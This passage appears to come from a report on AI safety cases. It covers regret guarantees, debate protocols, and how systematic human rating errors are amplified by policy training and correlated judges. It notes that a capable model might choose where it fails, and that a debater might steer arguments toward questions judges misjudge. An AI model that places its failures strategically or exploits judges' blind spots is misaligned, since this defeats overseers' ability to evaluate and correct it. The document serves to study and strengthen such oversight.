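An average error rate also does not identify which cases fail. As UK AISI points out, standard learning theory treats failures as random draws from the data distribution, but a sufficiently capable model might be able to choose where it fails. Buhl and colleagues therefore assume that every error has the worst possible effect, and try to show that the deployment can tolerate as many errors as the average rate allows. This is a sensible way to use an average guarantee, because it moves the burden of proof from the model's behaviour to the design of its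 environment. It still requires errors to be limited within each period, and periods to be isolated so that harm cannot build up across them.

For a version that measures lost value instead of counting bad actions, Buhl and colleagues suggest a shortfall of order

ρk√T + ρε′T

The second term accounts for the errors a system still makes after it has learned the game well. With ρ = 1, k = 1,000 and ε′ = 0.01, the first term is 10% of the total at stake after 100 million decisions, and the second is 1%. The two are equal at 10 billion decisions, and beyond that the second is larger. Further retraining never brings the shortfall below 1%. Buhl and colleagues do not think developers can make a strong safety argument from the sketch with current techniques.

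### Systematic errors in the labels

All these guarantees concern how well a system does according to its training signal. If that signal comes from human judgements, a perfect regret bound guarantees that the system predicts those judgements accurately, including the mistaken ones.

Buhl and colleagues expect random mistakes to average out over training, so these matter less than systematic mistakes, which do not. The debate safety case uses a model to simulate human judges, so it must show both that people's judgements have limited systematic error and that the simulation adds little more. A generalisation guarantee for reward models could support the second claim but not the first.

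Policy training can make a rare systematic error in human ratings much more common. Suppose 1% of the initial policy's responses are worthless but get the highest rating from people, who judge all the others correctly. A reward model with no prediction error learns these ratings exactly. Best-of-64 sampling then picks one of these worthless responses 47% of the time, as in the earlier example of an overestimated reward. New comparisons could reveal the reward model's error in that example, but here people rate the worthless responses highly in every round, so retraining repeats the error. To predict the eventual loss, developers need to know how often people misjudge the trained policy's outputs, which may be far more often than they misjudge the initial policy's.

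Repeated checks also provide less assurance when their errors are correlated. In the debate safety case, developers use a research paper only if it passes n separate debates. If each debate independently missed a given flaw 10% of the time, all three of three debates would miss it once in a thousand times. But if the judges share a bias that hides the flaw, all three may miss it.

Developers can look for systematic errors by testing judges on questions with known answers, for example in mathematics. Buhl and colleagues recommend such tests but warn that the results may not apply to questions whose answers nobody can check. It is also hard to say how much systematic error is acceptable. Buhl and colleagues restrict their agent to technical research questions, partly because they expect human judgement to be less biased on these than on questions of value.

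Training only on questions with known answers does not remove the difficulty. *Online guarantees and AI control* explains that many models fit these answers equally well, including one that predicts what the questioner would answer and one that gives the correct answer. The two differ only where the questioner is wrong. If developers cannot produce examples where they differ, they can neither train the model to give the correct answer nor test whether it does.

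UK AISI is looking for debate rules that would tolerate some systematic error by human judges. It assumes that judges are wrong on some fraction of questions, without knowing which, and aims to stop a debater from winning by steering the argument towards those questions. In one version, the system reports uncertainty whenever errors on that fraction of questions could reverse the answer. This requires an upper limit on how often judges are wrong, which has to come from studying them.
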